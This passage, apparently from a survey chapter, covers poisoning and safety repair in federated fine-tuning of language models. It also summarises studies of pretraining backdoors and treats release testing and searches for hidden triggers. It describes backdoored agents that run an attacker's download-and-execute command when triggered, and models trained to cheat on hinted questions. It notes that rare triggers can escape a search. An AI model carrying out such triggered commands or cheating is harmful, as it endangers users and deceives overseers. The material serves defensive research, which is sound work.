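Ye and colleagues proposed such a repair after the merging rules they tested failed against their attack. After the last round, the coordinator fine-tunes the merged LoRA adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some are safe responses to harmful requests, and the rest are ordinary helpful answers, meant to preserve helpfulness. If the repair used the same batch size as the federated rounds, it went through the examples eight times.

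The coordinator can take the examples from an existing dataset, have another model write them, or have the merged model write its own. To write them, a model first lists harmful requests. It then responds to each one, prompted by a note that the request is dangerous and needs a safe response. The training example keeps the request and the response but drops the note, so the merged model learns to respond safely without a reminder. Even an attacked model can write examples for its own repair, as long as it still refuses when a prompt tells it to.

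The table gives MD-Judge safety scores in per cent, with helpfulness out of ten in brackets. Three of the ten participants were hostile in every row except the first.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no repair | 66.15 (4.19) | 66.15 (4.19) | 43.27 (4.75) | 43.27 (4.75) |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 (4.14) | 11.35 (4.19) | 12.31 (4.54) | 5.78 (4.40) |
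| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.23 (4.11) | 34.32 (4.19) | 17.50 (4.85) | 13.27 (4.61) |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84.23 (4.23) | 83.08 (4.18) | 82.12 (4.33) | 72.50 (4.13) |
| Repair with the merged model's own examples | 72.88 (3.73) | 72.69 (3.89) | 57.69 (4.39) | 62.12 (4.33) |

Examples from another model worked best in every column. The existing dataset helped much less, and on WildChat with BeaverTails it recovered only 5 of the 31 points lost to the attack. The three sources each supplied 1,000 examples, so the difference must come from what the examples contained. On an unattacked WildChat model, the existing dataset barely changed the score, from 43.27 to 41.35. A coordinator therefore cannot assume that any given public collection of conversations will teach refusals.

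Self-repair lowered helpfulness in all four columns, most clearly from 4.14 to 3.73 with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. That drop is about as large as the spread between merging rules in runs without an attack (4.36 to 4.75), so on its own it is weak evidence. Because helpfulness fell in every column, a real effect is more likely.

The repair also worked in other conditions. With examples from another model, it raised the MD-Judge score to 80.77 in a federation of 50 participants and to 82.12 in one of 100. In a federation that trained Mistral-7B instead of Llama2-7B, it raised the string-matching score from 45.77 to 89.04, compared with 89.81 without an attack. In the run where half the honest data was programming examples, the repaired model solved 17.68 per cent of the programming problems, slightly more than before the attack.

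Ye and colleagues also varied the share of hostile participants, using WildChat and BeaverTails. With one attacker in ten, a share that Tao and colleagues did not measure, the string-matching score fell from 79.04 to 54.81, and repair raised it to 75.77. With two, three or four hostile participants, the score after repair was between 74 and 82.

### What the participants' safety data still adds

In every column of the table, repair with model-written examples raised the MD-Judge score above that of the federation without attackers, so the repair did more than undo the attack. Most of the final model's tendency to refuse probably came from the coordinator's own 1,000 examples.

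Other results support this. When Ye and colleagues repaired an unattacked WildChat model, again with another model's examples, it scored 74.62. The attacked WildChat models scored 82.12 and 72.50 after the same repair, so the attack made no consistent difference. The merging rule also mattered little. The repair produced scores between 82.31 and 88.08 after FedAvg and the six robust rules, and Krum, which had the highest score before the repair, had the lowest after it.

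This is partly because the coordinator's examples have full weight for 500 consecutive steps, and no other training follows. In a federation that draws three equal participants per round, each participant's update has a third of the weight in that round, and later rounds can overwrite it.

Self-repair depends more on whether the model was attacked earlier. It brought the unattacked WildChat model to 69.62 but the attacked ones only to 57.69 and 62.12. In self-repair, the merged model writes the safe responses, so damage to the model can carry over into the data meant to repair it.

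The participants contributed most clearly to the model's helpfulness. Ye and colleagues trained the pre-trained Llama2-7B on the generated repair data without a federation. The resulting model was safer but less helpful than one produced by ordinary local training. Using the same data after federated training raised safety without lowering helpfulness.

It is harder to tell whether the participants' own refusals added anything. Researchers would have to train two federations, one of them on data with the participants' refusals removed, and repair both models in the same way. They would also need different test requests, because AdvBench consists of openly harmful ones, which almost any chat model has learned to refuse. A hospital's refusals are more valuable where the coordinator lacks the hospital's knowledge, for example in telling a dangerous question about a drug dose from a routine one.

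A coordinator that only wants the model to refuse openly harmful requests probably does not need safety data from untrusted participants. Generated examples are easy to produce, and no participant can tamper with them. The reason to collect safety data from participants would be to handle specialist and contested requests, which these experiments did not include.

### Whose values the repair imposes

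*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that there is no value-neutral baseline to recover, because pre-training data already reflects certain norms and omissions, and alignment training adds the preferences of the institution that carries it out. On this view, a coordinator who repairs the merged model does not return it to an earlier and correct state, as the word "repair" suggests.

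The most successful version of the repair used safe responses from a model built by Mistral. The coordinator chose that model and wrote the note that prompted its responses, without input from the participants.

If the repair examples include refusals of questions about overdoses, 500 steps at full weight could reverse what a participant like the remote clinic, which prefers direct advice about drug doses, contributed. A dishonest coordinator could also use the repair to plant refusals on a topic of its choice, with less effort than any participant would need.

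Participants can check this step more easily than most others, because 1,000 examples are few enough to read. At one minute each, reading them all takes about 17 hours, which ten participants could share. The coordinator should publish the examples before training and let participants object. It should also give them the merged model from before and after the repair, so that they can ask both versions their own questions and look for answers that changed.

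The coordinator could further limit its own influence by including refusals only for rules that everyone accepted in advance, and by asking participants to supply the ordinary answers. Ye and colleagues did not test a dataset built this way. A hostile participant could try to slip bad examples into it, but everyone can read what the others supply, which they can't do in the federated rounds.

### Planted behaviour that survives clean training

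The repair examples contain harmful requests and everyday ones, but no hidden triggers. Fine-tuning mainly changes a model's answers to requests like those in the examples, so it may do little to change behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Ye and colleagues did not test their repair on such behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted behaviour can survive a great deal of clean training. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The trigger was either a kind of file path that could occur on a user's computer or a rare string of characters.

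The researchers then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. They used only clean data, in three stages: instruction tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, they measured how often the trigger still worked:

| After | File path (%) | Rare string (%) |
|---|---|---|
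| Instruction tuning | 92.0 | 13.1 |
| DPO | 91.3 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 10.5 |

In these rates, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The chance per try may be much lower. A rate of 92.7 per cent is compatible with an average of about 8 per cent per try. That may still be enough for an attacker, since a deployed agent could encounter the trigger many times.

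The file-path trigger worked better in larger models, with final rates of 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models never produced the command in response to ordinary command-line requests, and after pre-training the largest ones averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

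The study shows that a coordinator cannot count on clean safety training to remove a trigger that never appears in that training's data. However, its attacker supplied about 100 million tokens of pre-training data, while a participant in a federation may hold 500 examples and send a small adapter. The study therefore does not show that a trigger planted by a participant would survive a repair. The base model may also contain a trigger before anyone joins, and checks on the participants would not find it.

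Removal works much better when the developer already knows the trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by picking the wrong option that a hint in the prompt pointed to. They measured how often the hint switched a model's answer to that wrong option, counting only questions the model answered correctly without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this share rose from 26.1 per cent before the training to 70.3 per cent after it.

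Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that contained such hints, paired with correct reasoning and answers, cut the share to 5.9 per cent. These examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, so a coordinator can write them only after it has found the trigger or has a good idea of what it looks like.

### Safety that later training undoes

Participants may keep training the model after release, for instance to build the personal adapters discussed above. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that training on a handful of harmful examples can weaken an aligned model's safety training, and that harmless instruction data also weakened it measurably.

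He and colleagues measured the same problem for behaviour that a developer has already removed. Fine-tuning had cut the model's cheating rate to 5.9 per cent. The rate rose to 11.1 per cent when they then trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints, and to 35.5 per cent when they instead trained it on 2,000 examples of cheating.

One possible reason is that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argue in another paper. A model may learn to open with a refusal but learn much less about how to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. To address this, He and colleagues developed PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning in which some practice answers start partway through a saved bad answer and the model earns a reward for getting back to a good one.

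On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL cut the cheating rate to 2.0 per cent. The rate rose to 4.1 per cent after the unrelated training and to 21.8 per cent after the 2,000 bad examples. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 bad examples.

The researchers also tested a flaw that had no specific trigger. Training on insecure code had made GPT-OSS-20B give harmful answers to open questions 29.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on general safety data cut this to 3.83 per cent, but the rate rose to 14.82 per cent after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, it stayed below 2 per cent throughout. Unrelated reasoning data made little difference in this case.

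These experiments suggest that a coordinator should repair the model after the last federated round, because hostile participants could undo an earlier repair by continuing their attack. If the project continues after release, the coordinator has to repeat the repair. Repeated repair is possible, since Noh and Baek's coordinator retrained the merged model in every round.

### The release test: a baseline

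Before release, the coordinator needs to know whether the repaired model is safe enough and how federated training and the repair changed it. The order of the tests matters because later results mean little without a baseline.

Researchers get a baseline by running the same federation without attackers, but a real coordinator cannot do that because it does not know which participants are attackers. It can instead run a smaller federation with only the participants it trusts most. It can also score the base model, the merged model before repair, and a copy of the base model that received the same repair but no federated training. Comparing the repaired merged model with that copy would show what the participants added.

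A baseline may itself be poor, as it was in the WildChat federation. A model that matches its baseline may therefore be unfit for release, even though no attack has made it worse.

### Refusals, over-refusals and helpfulness

The coordinator next sends the model harmful requests and scores the answers by at least two methods, because the methods can disagree. For the LMSYS-Chat model without attackers, Rule, which looks for refusal phrases, scored 82.88 per cent of answers to the 520 AdvBench requests as safe, while the classifier MD-Judge scored 66.15 per cent as safe. These scores correspond to 431 and 344 answers, so at least 87 answers contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe by MD-Judge. A person should read those answers, because neither program can determine which rating is correct.

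Whether the repaired model appears safer than the one trained without attackers depends on the scorer. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the model repaired with another model's examples scored 84.23 on MD-Judge, compared with 66.15 for the model trained without attackers. On Rule, which uses string matching, it scored lower, at 77.31 compared with 82.88. Rule's list of stock phrases could miss some refusals, such as an example from Ye and colleagues that starts by saying the requested act is illegal. Their reward model, like MD-Judge, scored the repaired model higher. The repaired model was probably safer, but a coordinator that used only string matching would have concluded the opposite.

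Both scorers assess only the requests in the test set, so they can miss the same problems. Testing a model on openly harmful requests reveals little about its resistance to jailbreaks, as Zhu and colleagues showed. The test should therefore include jailbreaks and harmful requests from the participants' own fields. The coordinator should also fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data and repeat the test to see how quickly the refusals weaken.

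The coordinator should next test the model on harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. Ye and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so we don't know whether their repaired models had become too cautious. An average can also hide planted refusals. If a test has 10 harmless questions on each of 50 topics and the model refuses every question on one topic, the overall refusal rate rises by only 2 percentage points. The coordinator should therefore report refusals by topic and by the kind of user mentioned in the question, although this can still miss a topic that nobody thought to include.

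Helpfulness scores mainly show how much usefulness the model lost in the repair. They are poor at detecting attacks, which often left them almost unchanged, but they do help identify a model that has stopped misbehaving only because it no longer works. He and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried to remove cheating from Qwen3-4B by training against the bad answers. The cheating rate fell to 0.6 per cent, but the model then answered only 0.7 per cent of the questions with hints correctly.

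### Results for each participant

A high average can hide poor results for one participant. If the model chooses the preferred answer 95 per cent of the time for nine participants and 45 per cent for the tenth, the average is still 90 per cent. Jiang and colleagues propose reporting each participant's result, the worst result, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

Small test sets make these figures unreliable. If the model has a true rate of 80 per cent for each of ten participants, and each tests it on 50 preference pairs, then by chance alone the worst result will be about 71 per cent on average, and the gap between best and worst about 17 points. The coordinator should repeat the test with new pairs before concluding that the model treats any participant unfairly.

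Participants usually have to test the merged model themselves, since the test data is as private as the training data. A hostile participant can report a false score to hide damage or to demand changes in its favour. Commitments and spot checks can make lying riskier. The results also leave out people who use the model but don't belong to the federation.

### Searching for triggers

The coordinator can search for triggers by sending the model the same questions with and without a suspicious phrase and counting the answers that change. This is how He and colleagues measured the cheating they had planted. The phrases tested could include names of organisations, file paths, odd strings of characters and common opening words such as "Firstly", the trigger that Zhao and colleagues used.

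Such a search can fail even if it includes the right phrase. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the rare string worked on 10.5 per cent of prompts over 32 tries, which is compatible with an average of 0.35 per cent per try. At that rate, 100 tries with the correct string would have less than a one in three chance of revealing anything. The coordinator can estimate how sensitive its search is by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the model and asking a team that does not know the trigger to find it.

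No finite search can cover every phrase, so a clean result rules out only the phrases the coordinator tried, and only with a certain probability. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on what a deployed agent can do. An operator can run it in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls work whatever the trigger is, but they offer less protection when the harm is in the text of an answer.

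### A record of every round

If a test fails, the coordinator needs to find out when the problem began, so it should save the merged adapter after each round. It should also save the list of participants, their weights, the merging rule and, later, the repair examples. An adapter of the size used in the OpenFedLLM alignment runs takes only about 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per number, so 200 rounds take about 1.7 gigabytes.

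The saved versions also make the search quick. If the fault persists once it has appeared, the coordinator can test the version from the middle of the run, rule out the half where the fault can't have started, and repeat. With 200 rounds, this takes about eight tests. If a fault builds up slowly or comes and goes, it will be harder to tell when it started.

Restoring an earlier version of the model discards all later updates, including those from honest participants. The coordinator cannot simply subtract one bad update, because later participants trained from a model that contained it. Keeping the individual updates would let the coordinator investigate more closely, but they can reveal private text, and secure aggregation prevents it from seeing them.

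The coordinator could also alter its own record. Jiang and colleagues suggest logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and participants could keep copies of the hashes. Even with a complete record, the coordinator cannot recall copies of the model that users have already downloaded, so it should finish the tests before it distributes anything outside the federation.

### No shared benchmark

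Each project currently has to build its own version of this test. Jiang and colleagues state that no benchmark for distributed alignment exists and list evaluation among the field's open problems. Established tests such as MT-Bench measure overall quality but not how results differ between participants.

Safety scores from different papers are hard to compare because there is no common benchmark. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, an MD-Judge score of 77 after a defence would mean full recovery for Llama3.1-8B but would leave Qwen2.5-7B 19 points short of it. Other papers report attack success rates or string-matching results, and some start from chat models that already refuse harmful requests.

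Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark that would include hostile participants and use public preference datasets split by language, field or demographic group. It would also report how much communication and computing each participant uses. Their outline leaves out over-refusal and hidden triggers, both of which a coordinator has to check before release.

A public benchmark would also need attack data that its organisers keep secret. If the attacks were fixed and published, researchers could train their defences on data from the same sources, as Tao and colleagues did with their classifier. Defences could then score very well against known attacks and still fail against a participant with different data.
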